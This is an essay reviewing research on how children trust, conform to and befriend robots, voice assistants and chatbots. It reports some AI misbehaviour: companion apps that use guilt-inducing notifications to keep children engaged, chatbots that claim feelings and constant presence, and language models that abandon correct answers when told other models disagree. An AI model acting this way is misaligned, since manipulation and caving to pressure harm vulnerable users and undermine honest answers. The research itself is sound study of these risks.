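Voice assistants start with an advantage when young children decide whom to believe. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), children aged 4 to 6 chose between the assistant they knew best (Alexa, Siri or Google Home) and a human. The human was "a child like you" for 143 of the children and a teacher for 167. The children heard two answers to questions such as why lights turn on. One answer gave a cause, such as electricity flowing once the circuit is complete. The other was circular, saying in effect that the lights turn on because someone turned on the switch.

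In both experiments, more children preferred to ask the assistant, and more believed it. They rated its explanations as good even when they were circular, but rated the teacher's as good only when they gave a cause. Their ratings of the other child's explanations were at chance whether or not the explanations gave a cause. These results make it hard to predict how children will treat an AI peer, which is a machine in the role of a child. The comparison also favored the assistant, because the children were familiar with the device, while the teacher and the peer were only pictures. An experimenter read out all the answers.

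Studies of language models are fewer and smaller. For *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Almost all (98%) chose a doctor over a chatbot, but only 60% chose an ordinary grown-up over one. Some children said they chose based on the person's credibility, others on how comfortable they would feel. The children recognized that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but has never been ill.

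Children also need to know who is speaking to keep track of how often that speaker is right. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, showed 37 American children aged 6 to 10 texts and pictures, half made by humans and half by AI. The children identified the source 49% of the time, no better than chance, and adults did so 59% of the time. Children who used more technology at home did worse. The AI material came from older systems, such as the first version of Gemini, and material from newer systems is probably harder to spot.

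Little is still known about what children do when an AI's answer is only partly correct. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) examines this with a game in which an AI agent gives children aged 8 to 10 partly correct suggestions, and researchers observe whether the children verify and correct them. The study has 12 children, four for each of three styles of agent, which is enough to see how children check suggestions but not to estimate how often they do.

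### Chatbots that children design

In all these studies, adults decided what a reliable machine looks like. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) let 115 American students aged 8 to 18 decide for themselves. The students built 119 chatbots, writing a purpose, a personality and rules for each and setting four traits to low, medium or high (scored 1 to 3). The traits were formality, confidence (how certain the chatbot sounded), transparency (how openly it explained its reasoning and limits) and assertiveness (how firmly it stood by an answer when the user objected).

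Younger students cared more than older ones about a chatbot sounding confident. The average rating for confidence was 2.68 among second and third graders, 2.62 among those aged 10 to 13, and 2.29 among those aged 14 to 18. Ratings for transparency rose with age, from 2.18 in the youngest group to 2.28 in the middle group and 2.59 in the oldest. In interviews, the oldest group said that a trustworthy chatbot admits its limits, while the middle group talked more about whether it was kind and did its job. The researchers did not interview the youngest children, but one teacher recalled a child who couldn't trust a character from a class story because it had eaten everyone's picnic.

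Of the 34 chatbots that the middle group built for fun, five gave wrong answers on purpose and five gave nonsense. One student, who had made a chatbot that gave wrong answers and another about science, called both trustworthy because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". A selective trust experiment would rank the first as less trustworthy because its answers were wrong. This student was judging predictability, and a chatbot that is always wrong is very predictable. By the same standard, Alice, which researchers built to make a middle-schooler's mistakes, is a trustworthy teammate. A child who calls an AI peer trustworthy may only mean that it does what it was built to do.

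Students edited the chatbot's rules the most, making 31% of all their edits there. One said that telling the chatbot to double-check its information had helped a lot with its made-up answers. Students may have learned from the software that clear instructions prevent such answers, because it secretly rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent and wrong whenever a student's instructions were vague, and stopped once the instructions were clear. An ordinary chatbot can still make things up even when its rules are very clear.

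The age differences are also less certain than they look. The middle group attended a two-day camp, the oldest met online over six weeks, and the youngest used a different version of the software in summer school. The oldest group built only 17 of the chatbots.

### Facts and secrets

Researchers use "trust" for several different measurements. Asking children whom they would go to for an answer measures what they expect before anyone has said anything. Asking which answer is right measures whether they believe a particular claim. Asking whom they would tell a secret measures liking, and perhaps an expectation that the listener will keep it, but has little to do with accuracy.

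These measures can give different results for the same machine. The children in Stower and colleagues' study believed the more accurate informant about names, but generally preferred the robot socially. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* reports that they more often chose it as a friend and as someone to share secrets with. They also tended to say that an unreliable human, but not an unreliable robot, had made mistakes on purpose. A child may therefore stop believing the facts a character states but still confide in it. However, a child who chooses a robot when asked about sharing secrets might not actually tell it any.

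As children get older, they seem to pay more attention to which machine suits which question. *The Minds That Matter* describes an experiment in which 96 participants saw pictures of robots that supposedly had a mind, a heart or only a body. Half learned new facts from the robots, and half considered social choices, such as how many cookies to give. A preference for the names the "mind" robot gave to things appeared only at around seven and a half to eight years old.

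Children may choose a source for reasons other than trust. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children’s learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, asked 131 fourth and fifth graders in Buenos Aires how they would prepare a school presentation due in three hours. They named a website, a book or another non-human source 74% of the time, and most of these were digital. But those who chose a person rated the answer they expected as more trustworthy (6.1 out of 7) than those who chose a non-human source did (5.1). Many may have picked the quickest source because of the short deadline.

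### Whether trust in machines rises or falls with age

Some of these studies suggest that younger children trust machines more, and others that older children do.

| Source | Ages | What children chose between | Change with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stower and colleagues | 3–6 | A robot and a human | Older children leaned more toward the human |
| Baumann and colleagues | 3 and 5 | A competent robot and an incompetent human | Only 5-year-olds preferred the robot |
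| Flanagan and colleagues | 4–7 | Following or ignoring one partner | Older children followed both robots and humans less |
| Haber and colleagues | 4–6 | A voice assistant and a teacher | 6-year-olds leaned more toward the teacher than 4-year-olds did |
| Earlier study cited by Goldstein and colleagues | 4–12 | Digital sources and people | Older children relied more on digital sources |

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from the choices the studies gave children. Baumann and colleagues' 5-year-olds picked the robot because it had been right, so with age children relied more on past accuracy rather than growing fonder of machines. When both informants have been right, children can't use accuracy to choose between them, so the robot's appeal can decide the choice, and this appeal seems to fade as children get older. The older children in Flanagan and colleagues' game were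 more cautious with everyone.

*Honest machines?*, a 2024 review, distinguishes social over-trust from epistemic over-trust, which is believing too readily what a machine says. Ozturk and colleagues cite it as finding that older children are less susceptible to human-like features but more likely to trust a machine's information. On this view, the greater risk shifts from a friendly voice at age 4 to an authoritative answer at age 10.

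Haber and colleagues found that 4-year-olds preferred a voice assistant for science questions, but Goldstein and colleagues cite another experiment in which 4- and 5-year-olds preferred to learn facts from a person. Familiarity might explain both results. Younger children tend to favor people they know, and the children in Haber and colleagues' study chose between a familiar device and a photograph of an unfamiliar teacher.

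## How children learn norms from AI and conform to it

Children can learn facts from an AI character, and they can also learn how to behave. A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how its members should behave, and a child could learn one from a machine in at least four ways. Mina, the 6-year-old with the plush fox, might copy what a toy robot does with its blocks. She might start using one of her fox's phrases, or accept a rule it states, such as "we always take turns". If three characters in a game all gave the same answer, she might give it too, even if she had been about to give a different one.

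### Copying actions and accepting rules

Children begin copying robots in their first year. According to *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of studies with infants and toddlers, babies aged 6 to 8 months imitated a humanoid robot's movements. Toddlers aged 1 to 3 copied what robots did with objects, such as assembling and shaking a rattle, whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. They copied a robot more if they had interacted with it beforehand, but still copied people more often.

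A toddler who shakes a rattle may only want to hear the noise, so researchers test whether children see an action as correct by watching whether they object when someone does it differently. Hardecker and colleagues (2023) explain that a child who protests expects everyone to follow the rule, not just the child's own playmates. Rakoczy, Hamann and colleagues (2010) used this test with simple games. From age 3, children learned the rules from an adult rather than from another child, and they protested when someone broke them.

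The wording of a rule also matters. In an experiment by Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), an adult or another child endorsed items that the children had not preferred. The children gave up their own preference more often when the speaker presented the choice as the convention than when the speaker presented it as a personal liking, whether the speaker was an adult or a child. An AI character that says "this is how we do it here" may influence children more than one that says "I like this one", but that is an inference, since the speakers in the experiment were human. Children aged 3 to 6 are less likely to adopt or teach a way of using a tool when a robot demonstrates it than when a person does.

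### A word learned from a machine

In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) used an invented word to test whether 22 children aged 5 to 10 would pick up a way of speaking. Each child talked with an animated character on a tablet, whose lines were supplied by a hidden researcher. The character told the child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that the word "bungo" would remind it to speed up. When it slowed down, 14 of the children said "bungo" at once, and the other eight needed one to three reminders.

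Each child then talked with a second character, a parent and a researcher, all of whom slowed their speech without explaining why. The parents did so again at home.

| Partner | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The children said the word to the second character matter-of-factly. With a parent, most turned it into a game, and several parents described it as an inside joke. With the researcher, most waited politely through very slow questions. Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children readily learn a routine from a machine but choose where to use it.

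The design allows other explanations. The researcher always came after the parent and was conducting an interview, so the children may have been responding to the formality as much as to a stranger. The study also tested one made-up word, "bungo", in a single session, and the children had no earlier habits of using it to unlearn.

Parents worry more about manners. A voice assistant obeys commands that don't include "please," so a child might stop saying it to people as well. Hiniker and colleagues note that other researchers had already called for a "politeness mode" in response, and GeekWire reports that concern about children's habits led to new features in devices such as Amazon's Echo Dot. After the experiment, Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that talking with an agent might still subtly affect the language or tone children use with other people.

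The bungo result does little to settle this, because the character taught the word openly, whereas a child would lose the habit of saying "please" gradually, over hundreds of requests that worked just as well without it. The fact that some children thank chatbots doesn't settle it either, because manners toward a machine are weak evidence of how a child will later ask a person for something.

### Two reasons to follow a group

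Conformity means changing one's answer or behavior to match a group's. Psychologists distinguish two motives for it. In informational conformity, a person follows the group because its members may know better. In normative conformity, the person wants to fit in or to avoid the social consequences of standing out.

Following a group for information can be rational. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of three informants is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of them just repeat the first, the chance stays at 70%. AI characters that share one language model are closer to the second case. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, point out that anyone can create many agents from the same source of data, so the number of agents that agree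 has no bearing on whether they are right.

Children's private answers help show whether they conform because they think the group is right or only to fit in, since a child who only wants to fit in has no reason to give the group's answer in secret. Parenting Science describes two experiments in which the psychologists Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello seated preschoolers in groups of four with picture books, one of which secretly differed from the others. In the first, 18 of the 24 children with the odd book gave the majority's wrong answer at least once, and ten did so on most trials. In the second, children conformed less often when they could answer without the others knowing, but some still did.

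### Three robots and an eye test

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read et al., 2018) provides the best-known evidence that machines can exert this kind of pressure on children. The study adapted a 1950s experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each real participant was placed in a group of people working for Asch, who all named the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real participants went along with them on about a third of those 12 rounds.

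Vollmer and colleagues replaced Asch's helpers with three Nao robots, each 58 centimeters tall, called Snap, Crackle and Pop. The robots had different voices and eye colors. They blinked, turned to look at the screen, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. The experimenter made eye contact with them and spoke to them as if they were participants too.

Sixty adults took part first. Twenty did the task alone, twenty with three people who gave wrong answers on cue, and twenty with the robots. The adults were less accurate when they answered with the three people, but not when they answered with the robots. The 43 children, aged 7 to 9, came from one primary school in the Plymouth area of England. The experimenter told them they were taking an "eye test". About half did it alone, and the rest answered aloud after the three robots had spoken.

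Children who were alone got 87% right, and those with the robots got 75%, according to the University of Plymouth. In the six rounds where the robots answered correctly, the children with robots did no worse than the children who were alone, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

Reports of the experiment often quote a figure of 74%, which is the share of the children's wrong answers that matched the robots' answer on the 12 rounds when the robots were wrong. It is not the share of children who conformed, or the share of all answers that matched the robots'. If the children had chosen at random between the two wrong lines, about 50% of their wrong answers would have matched.

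The published statistics imply that the 22 children in the robot group gave 65 wrong answers out of 264 on those rounds, and that 48 of the 65 matched the robots', so the children gave the robots' wrong answer about 18% of the time. But children working alone were wrong 13% of the time, and if they chose the two wrong lines equally often, 6% to 7% of their answers would have matched the robots' by chance. The robots therefore probably changed about one answer in nine. By the same kind of calculation, the adults gave their human companions' wrong answer about 12% of the time.

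Vollmer and colleagues call this normative conformity because the correct line was easy to see. But children who were wrong 13% of the time on their own may sometimes have been unsure, and three robots that agreed would have looked like evidence. Every child answered aloud rather than in private, so the results don't show whether children conformed to fit in or because they thought the robots might be right. The children may also have been deferring to the adult, who had treated the robots as if their answers counted. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that it would still be pressure exerted through the robots.

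The study had no comparison group in which other children gave the wrong answers, because it is hard to train several children to do this convincingly. We therefore don't know whether robots influence children as much as classmates do. Each child faced the robots with no other child present, and nobody tested the children later to see whether the effect lasted. The robots also had bodies, voices and a gaze, which a character in a text chat lacks.

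It is also unclear why the adults resisted. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer says that children may have seen such small robots as on their own level. The task may also partly explain the adults' resistance. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes another experiment by Salomons and colleagues in which people did conform to a group of robots under a different procedure.

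### Groups of language-model agents

More recent studies have used software agents instead of robots. Song and colleagues had 94 participants discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents, which made the same arguments in every condition. Participants who talked with several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further toward the agents' opinions than those who talked with one. Some said they wanted to belong to the group. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and they led more people to reject the arguments altogether. Younger participants were more susceptible, but the study did not examine children.

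*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment in which 348 adults answered factual questions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They received advice from simple prediction programs, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The adults relied too heavily on the advice when the AI advisers largely agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, as a single dissenter had in Asch's experiments. Presenting the advisers as more human did not make people conform more on average, which is a reason to doubt that a character's face and name create the pressure.

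Language models also conform to each other. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models by telling them that several other models all disagreed with them. The models abandoned a correct answer 22.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of the time when they had to recall a fact without any options. Two AI characters that see each other's messages may therefore agree because one has conformed to the other, and a child watching them could easily mistake this for two separate opinions.

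None of these experiments tested children, and no published study appears to test whether a group of language-model characters can make a child conform, either alone or among other children. *Who will you imitate?* comes closer to a real group by studying how children aged 9 to 13 and robots influence each other in an imitation game.

### Sharing, honesty and breaking rules

Experiments on moral behavior usually pair a child with a single machine. In *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?*, Peter, Kühne and Barco (2021) had 61 children aged 8 to 10 play four rounds of a game alongside a robot. After each round, the child and the robot could give away stickers. Children who saw a generous robot gave more stickers than those who saw a less generous one. The robot's generosity affected whether children gave any stickers in the first round only, but its effect on how many they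 gave was clearest in the last round. Since both groups saw a robot give something, we can't tell whether the generous robot raised children's giving or the less generous one lowered it.

The generous robot also led children to think that sharing is more common among other children. *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs* (2026) reports that children's beliefs about what is common affect their beliefs about what is right. Together, these findings suggest that an AI peer could change a child's idea of normal behavior without stating any rule, though no experiment has tested both steps in the same children.

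A machine may also influence children just by watching them. In *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior* (Li, Liu and Pang, 2025), 3-year-olds shared an average of 3.59 stickers when a robot was watching and 1.59 when nobody was. The 5-year-olds shared about the same number either way (3.11 and 3.30). According to the abstract, this part of the study had 162 children, or roughly 27 for each combination of age and observer. The title of an earlier study it cites, by Okumura and colleagues, suggests that 5-year-olds do care about their reputation with a robot after they have interacted with it. Prior interaction might explain why the two studies differ.

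There is less evidence on honesty, and it doesn't come from research on children. In *Robot Gaze Behavior Affects Honesty in Human-Robot Interaction*, participants were less likely to lie after a robot had looked at them in response to an earlier lie, but a look after a truthful answer made no difference.

Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018), in *My Doll Says It's OK*, tested moral judgment and rule-breaking with My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looked and sounded like a toddler. Forty children aged 4 to 10 judged whether five acts were okay. Two were moral violations (teasing and hitting another child), and three broke conventions, such as standing up during story time. Some children then played tic-tac-toe with the doll, and others played with an adult. When these children answered the questions again, their partner said each act was okay. A third group answered twice with no partner.

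The adult changed the children's answers about conventions but had no reliable effect on their moral judgments, while the doll had the opposite pattern of effects. This would be troubling if it held up, but the doll group had only 12 children and there were just two moral questions. A statistically significant effect on one set of questions but not the other also does not show that the doll influenced the two differently. Williams and colleagues suggest that some children were testing the doll. One boy stared at Cayla after it approved of teasing, answered "not OK", and then answered "OK" to the next three questions.

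The doll had almost no success at getting children to break a rule. A researcher gave 31 of the children a box with a treat inside, asked them not to open it and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look. One boy moved the box out of the way and told the doll, Cayla, that it was being "very naughty". Eight children opened the box, six of them with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, about as long as those with no partner (4 minutes 53 seconds).

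Cayla had a limited set of recorded lines and could not answer the boy's objection. A language model can respond to what a child says and try another argument, so this null result may not apply to current toys. In another study that Williams and colleagues describe, children were as likely to tell a secret to a robot as to an adult, after similar amounts of prompting.

### A playmate that never objects

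Children also learn norms from what happens when they break them. If Mina takes two turns in a row in a board game, a friend will probably complain, and may refuse to go on until Mina gives a turn back. BOLD's *Young children don't blindly adopt adult norms* describes children learning rules partly through this kind of negotiation and explanation. The psychologists Marco Schmidt and Michael Tomasello suggest that children enforce norms to identify with their community (Medical Xpress, 2012). Mina therefore learns from her friend's complaint that she has broken the rule and that the rule belongs to the group.

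Most AI characters are much more accommodating. If the fox cheerfully lets Mina take a second turn, she learns that taking it has no consequences. Children already seem to expect machines to be forgiving. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (2023), children thought unequal sharing was fairer when a robot got less than when a child did, and they expected the child to be more upset. The difference grew with age. Education Week (2026) reports a similar concern from Stanford University researchers, who found that even short conversations with an agreeable chatbot can undermine "social friction", the tensions people ordinarily have to work through with each other.

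Children might carry such lessons over to their friends, but this is an inference, and the existing evidence is mixed. The children in the bungo study used a machine's routine selectively, so children might also apply the fox's easygoing rules only with the fox. But the children who played with the generous robot drew conclusions from it about other children, so an AI peer that tolerates grabbing could similarly make grabbing seem normal.

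An accommodating character can still give children some practice with norms. The boy who scolded Cayla was firmly enforcing a rule. But he could not get from the doll the experience of being corrected by someone whose company he might lose. A child who spends an hour with a character and the school day with classmates will get plenty of that experience from the classmates, so the concern applies mainly to children with few other playmates.

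## How children come to treat an AI as a friend

A playmate that never objects is also easy to like. Mina's fox knows her name, asks about her day and is never busy. If she comes to treat it as a friend, she will probably do so gradually. She meets it, it says something about itself, and she tells it something in return. Later it brings up what she said. In time she may go to it before anyone else. Developers influence every step through the persona they write, the character's questions and praise, its memory and its notifications. Studies with children mostly cover the early steps, usually with robots. Most evidence on the later steps comes from adults.

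### First contact

Children need very little persuading to treat an AI as a friend. In *On sharing and caring* (2022), van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 293 children aged 7 to 10 talk with a Nao robot for three or four minutes in an Amsterdam science museum. Each child asked it eight set questions, such as whether it had brothers or sisters, while an experimenter controlled its answers. The robot stood still and did not blink or greet anyone. Even so, the children's average rating was about 3.5 out of 5 for a set of statements that included "Nao is a friend" and "I feel comfortable around Nao".

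Children mean different things by "friend" at different ages. Van Straten and colleagues note that intimacy, such as trust and the sharing of secrets, becomes more important to friendship during the primary school years and may not fully develop until mid-adolescence. A 7-year-old may call a robot a friend because it was fun to talk to, while a 15-year-old who calls a chatbot a friend may mean that they have told it things they have told nobody else.

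The persona matters most at this step. According to the University of Amsterdam, Caroline van Straten's doctoral research found that children may see a robot as a potential friend regardless of what they know about its limitations. She suggests that a cute, humanlike robot may encourage children to see it as a peer, while a more mechanical one might not. A character on a screen has a name, a face and a life story instead of a body.

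### When the character talks about itself

People often become close by telling each other increasingly private things. To see whether this works for a machine, the Amsterdam researchers varied what the robot said about itself. It told half the children only facts. It told the other half about its weaknesses, for instance that the researchers would replace it with a newer robot if it began to malfunction, and said that it didn't usually talk about such things. Separately, the researchers had the robot ask half the children four questions in return, such as what sport they liked.

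The robot's personal talk made no difference to closeness or trust. It slightly lowered the children's belief that the robot understood their feelings, from 3.45 to 3.25 out of 5. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the robot may have shared too much too soon. Some children also doubted that it was confiding in them because they knew many others were taking part in the same experiment, a clue that a child alone with an app does not have.

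Having the robot ask questions worked better. Children who were asked questions trusted the robot more (4.09 against 3.85) and believed more strongly that it understood their thoughts (3.34 against 3.06), though they felt no closer to it. By the study's figures, that belief accounts for a little under half of the difference in trust. The questions also made the conversations longer, so the extra time may have contributed.

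Teenagers may respond differently to personal talk. Van Straten and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which high-school students felt closer to a robot that gradually revealed worry, embarrassment and loneliness than to one that gave only facts. These human feelings may be easier to sympathize with than an overheating motor, and a language model can express them in every message.

### Two ways of answering an upset student

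*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), by a different team from the Fluffo study, tested how adolescents react to that kind of language. The team recruited 284 American parent-child pairs online, with children aged 11 to 15. Parents and children read the same two short chats, in which a student complains to an AI that classmates ignored the student's ideas for a group project.

In the relational version, the AI says that it cares, is proud of the student and is always there to listen. In the transparent version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it talks about what many students go through. Both versions encourage the student to speak to the group and are almost the same length.

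Among the adolescents, 67% preferred the relational version, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Among the parents, the figures were 53%, 29% and 18%. These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted to chat with neither, including 31 adolescents. With those 31 included, about 60% of the adolescents preferred the relational version.

| Adolescents' average rating (1–5) | Relational | Transparent |
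|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found the two versions similarly helpful, because the difference was not statistically significant in a model that adjusted for background traits. But the difference, 0.41 points, is larger than the difference in trust and would be significant in a simple comparison of the two averages. The transparent version probably did seem a little less helpful, which may be a drawback of a plainer style.

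Adolescents who preferred the relational version had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one. They also reported more stress and anxiety. Their relationships with other children were worse than those of adolescents who liked both versions equally, but not reliably worse than those of the transparent group. Depressive symptoms did not differ.

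On the anxiety scale, 50 is average and most people score between 40 and 60. Those who preferred the relational version averaged 51.3, close to the norm, so they were not a troubled group. Those who preferred the transparent version were calmer than average, at 44.9, but there were only about 35 of them.

Preferring one of two transcripts also doesn't show that adolescents would depend on a chatbot, since they read somebody else's conversation only once. To find dependence, researchers would have to follow adolescent chatbot users for months and see whether they struggle to stop or turn to people less. First impressions can also fade. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an earlier study in which 118 people chatted with a bot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Over time they liked it less and told it less about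 themselves, and they did not end up seeing it as a friend.

The comparison also doesn't show what causes what. Stress may make a relational style more appealing, but 58% of the adolescents had already used a companion app, which could have affected both their stress and their preference. The two versions differed in several ways, including praise, promises and the use of "I", so we can't tell which differences made the relational one more appealing.

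### What the child tells it, and what it remembers

None of the children in the Amsterdam museum told the robot anything private. Their relatives could stay in the room, and the robot asked about things like their favorite color. Van Straten and colleagues suspect that closeness depends more on what the child shares than on what the robot does. In one study they cite, children who told an animated robot more about themselves felt more connected to it. In another, mood improved more among children who thought they had shared more with a robot. Both findings are correlations, and a child who already likes a robot will probably tell it more.

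Emotional questions are the design feature that invites this sharing. In a study of children with diabetes, even a robot's ordinary questions about their hobbies and illness made them more interested in a second conversation, though the questions did not change how they felt about the robot. A company that earns money from repeated use has a reason to include such questions whether or not they make a child feel closer to the robot.

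Persistent memory then lets the agent use the child's answers later. If the fox asks Mina how a quarrel ended, she has good evidence that it was listening. Since the Amsterdam children put more trust in a robot that seemed to understand their thoughts, a remembered quarrel could plausibly raise trust further, though that experiment did not test memory. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already used AI companions chatted with a new bot once a week for a month, and the researchers gave it the earlier conversations each time. Every participant's bot had this memory, so the study can't show how much difference memory made.

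Memory also makes a character harder to replace, because a new toy would have no record of the quarrel and Mina would have to explain it again.

### Always there

A chatbot can answer at any hour, while a human friend has to sleep, eat dinner and do homework. The promise in the relational transcript to be there "anytime" is therefore nearly true, as long as the company keeps the service running. In *AI Friends*, Koetsier reports on a study from Aalto University in Finland suggesting that this constant support makes human relationships seem harder by comparison, because people are unpredictable and sometimes disappointing.

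Notifications let the software start the conversation. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that companion apps use tactics ranging from arousing curiosity to inducing guilt. A message saying that a character misses the child could do both. It could easily lead a child to open the app more often without necessarily making the child more attached.

Few people given a chatbot for a study come to rely on it. In a five-week study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, people who talked with chatbots about their lives for roughly ten minutes a day became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

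People who chose a companion app for themselves may be more likely to stay with it. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start tended to confide in them more and use them more for companionship at the second survey. But a quarter of the 439 had left Character.AI, and using it for companionship at the start did not make people more likely to continue. The study covered users in general, not children specifically.

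### One-sided bonds

Children were attached to characters long before chatbots existed. In 1956, the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "parasocial" for a viewer's one-sided relationship with a television performer, who doesn't know the viewer exists. Such a bond, like one with an AI character, takes little effort and carries no risk of rejection.

Some children's programs imitate conversation. Dora the Explorer asks a question, pauses, and praises the viewer whatever the viewer says. Mina's fox responds to what she says and may bring it up again the next day. Because the conversation goes both ways, a child may find it harder to notice that the relationship is one-sided and that the fox has nothing at stake in it.

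Children can also share television characters with classmates in a way they can't share a private chatbot. Every child in a class can watch the same episode of *Dora* and act it out at recess, but only Mina has heard what the fox told her. A television episode also ends, and its makers have checked every line, whereas a language model writes its replies during the conversation and can continue for as long as the child does.

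### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Researchers offer two explanations for why people who use AI for company tend to be lonelier. The compensation hypothesis is that lonely people turn to AI to make up for a lack of human company. The displacement hypothesis is that AI takes up time and attention that would otherwise go to people. The two effects can reinforce each other.

Surveys of young people link loneliness to using AI as a friend, but they don't show which causes the other. Gault reports that in the Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, and those with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. Kim and colleagues cite a similar result among Danish high-school students. Children's own explanations fit the compensation hypothesis. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*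 that they use chatbots when stressed, lonely or anxious, as well as for homework.

Studies that follow the same people over time can show which came first. Kim and colleagues cite one in which anxiety and depression at age 13 predicted a stronger tendency to use technology for company or escape, which can increase dependence on AI. This supports compensation, at least as an explanation of why some adolescents start.

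Whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness in adults depends on how researchers measure loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports on a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

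Zhang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with chatbot use displacing time with other people. At the second survey, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which is very small for any one person. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person time in the same survey, so some users may have turned to the app because they were already seeing fewer people.

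Experiments give clearer evidence about causes, but the main trial of a companion app involved adults. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people aged 18 to 72 to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

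Participants who began with a stronger wish for company attributed more human traits to Replika. Those who attributed more human traits to it also reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones, but a separate measure of social health did not show these effects. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using Replika, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing the word games. The researchers had assigned and paid these adults to use the app, so the results may not apply well to a 13-year-old who seeks out a chatbot character.

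The best experimental evidence that AI displaces contact with other people comes from people who mostly used AI for work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The experiment did not study children, but they also ask each other for help. A child who checks fractions with a chatbot has one less reason to message a classmate, even if the child never thinks of the chatbot as a friend.

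Compensation therefore seems the better explanation of why lonely adolescents start talking to AI. Displacement probably also happens, but the measured effects are small and come mostly from adults. The effects could be smaller for children, who see classmates at school every day regardless, or larger, because children are still learning how to keep friends. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), the researcher Ha argues that teenagers learn relationship skills through emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family. According to EducationHQ, Ha and colleagues highlight the risk that teenagers will talk with AI instead of other people and so avoid difficult discussions with friends. That concern is reasonable, but measuring any loss of these skills would require following such teenagers for years.

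### Practice, comfort and a place to ask

Supporters of AI companions have to meet the same standard. Kim and colleagues cite interviews in which parents described chatbots as a place to rehearse difficult social situations without embarrassment. Both transcripts in Kim and colleagues' paper end with the student planning to speak to the group the next day. To show that rehearsal works, researchers would need to know whether real students then speak up, and whether the conversation goes better than it would have without practice.

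There is better evidence that chatbots give comfort, but the comfort may not last or may not require a chatbot. In a four-week study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 981 people talked with ChatGPT every day and became slightly less lonely. The study had no comparison group, and people who talked with ChatGPT longer were lonelier. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with nearly 300 first-semester university students. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with a very supportive AI companion, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. A chatbot may still be worth having when a child is upset at midnight, as a diary is, but it should not be expected to cure loneliness.

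A place to ask private questions may be the most useful of the three, especially for a child who would otherwise ask nobody. But its value depends on how good the answers are, and some adolescents have died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. The children in Amsterdam trusted a robot more after it asked them four bland questions, even though the questions gave them no information about whether its advice was good.

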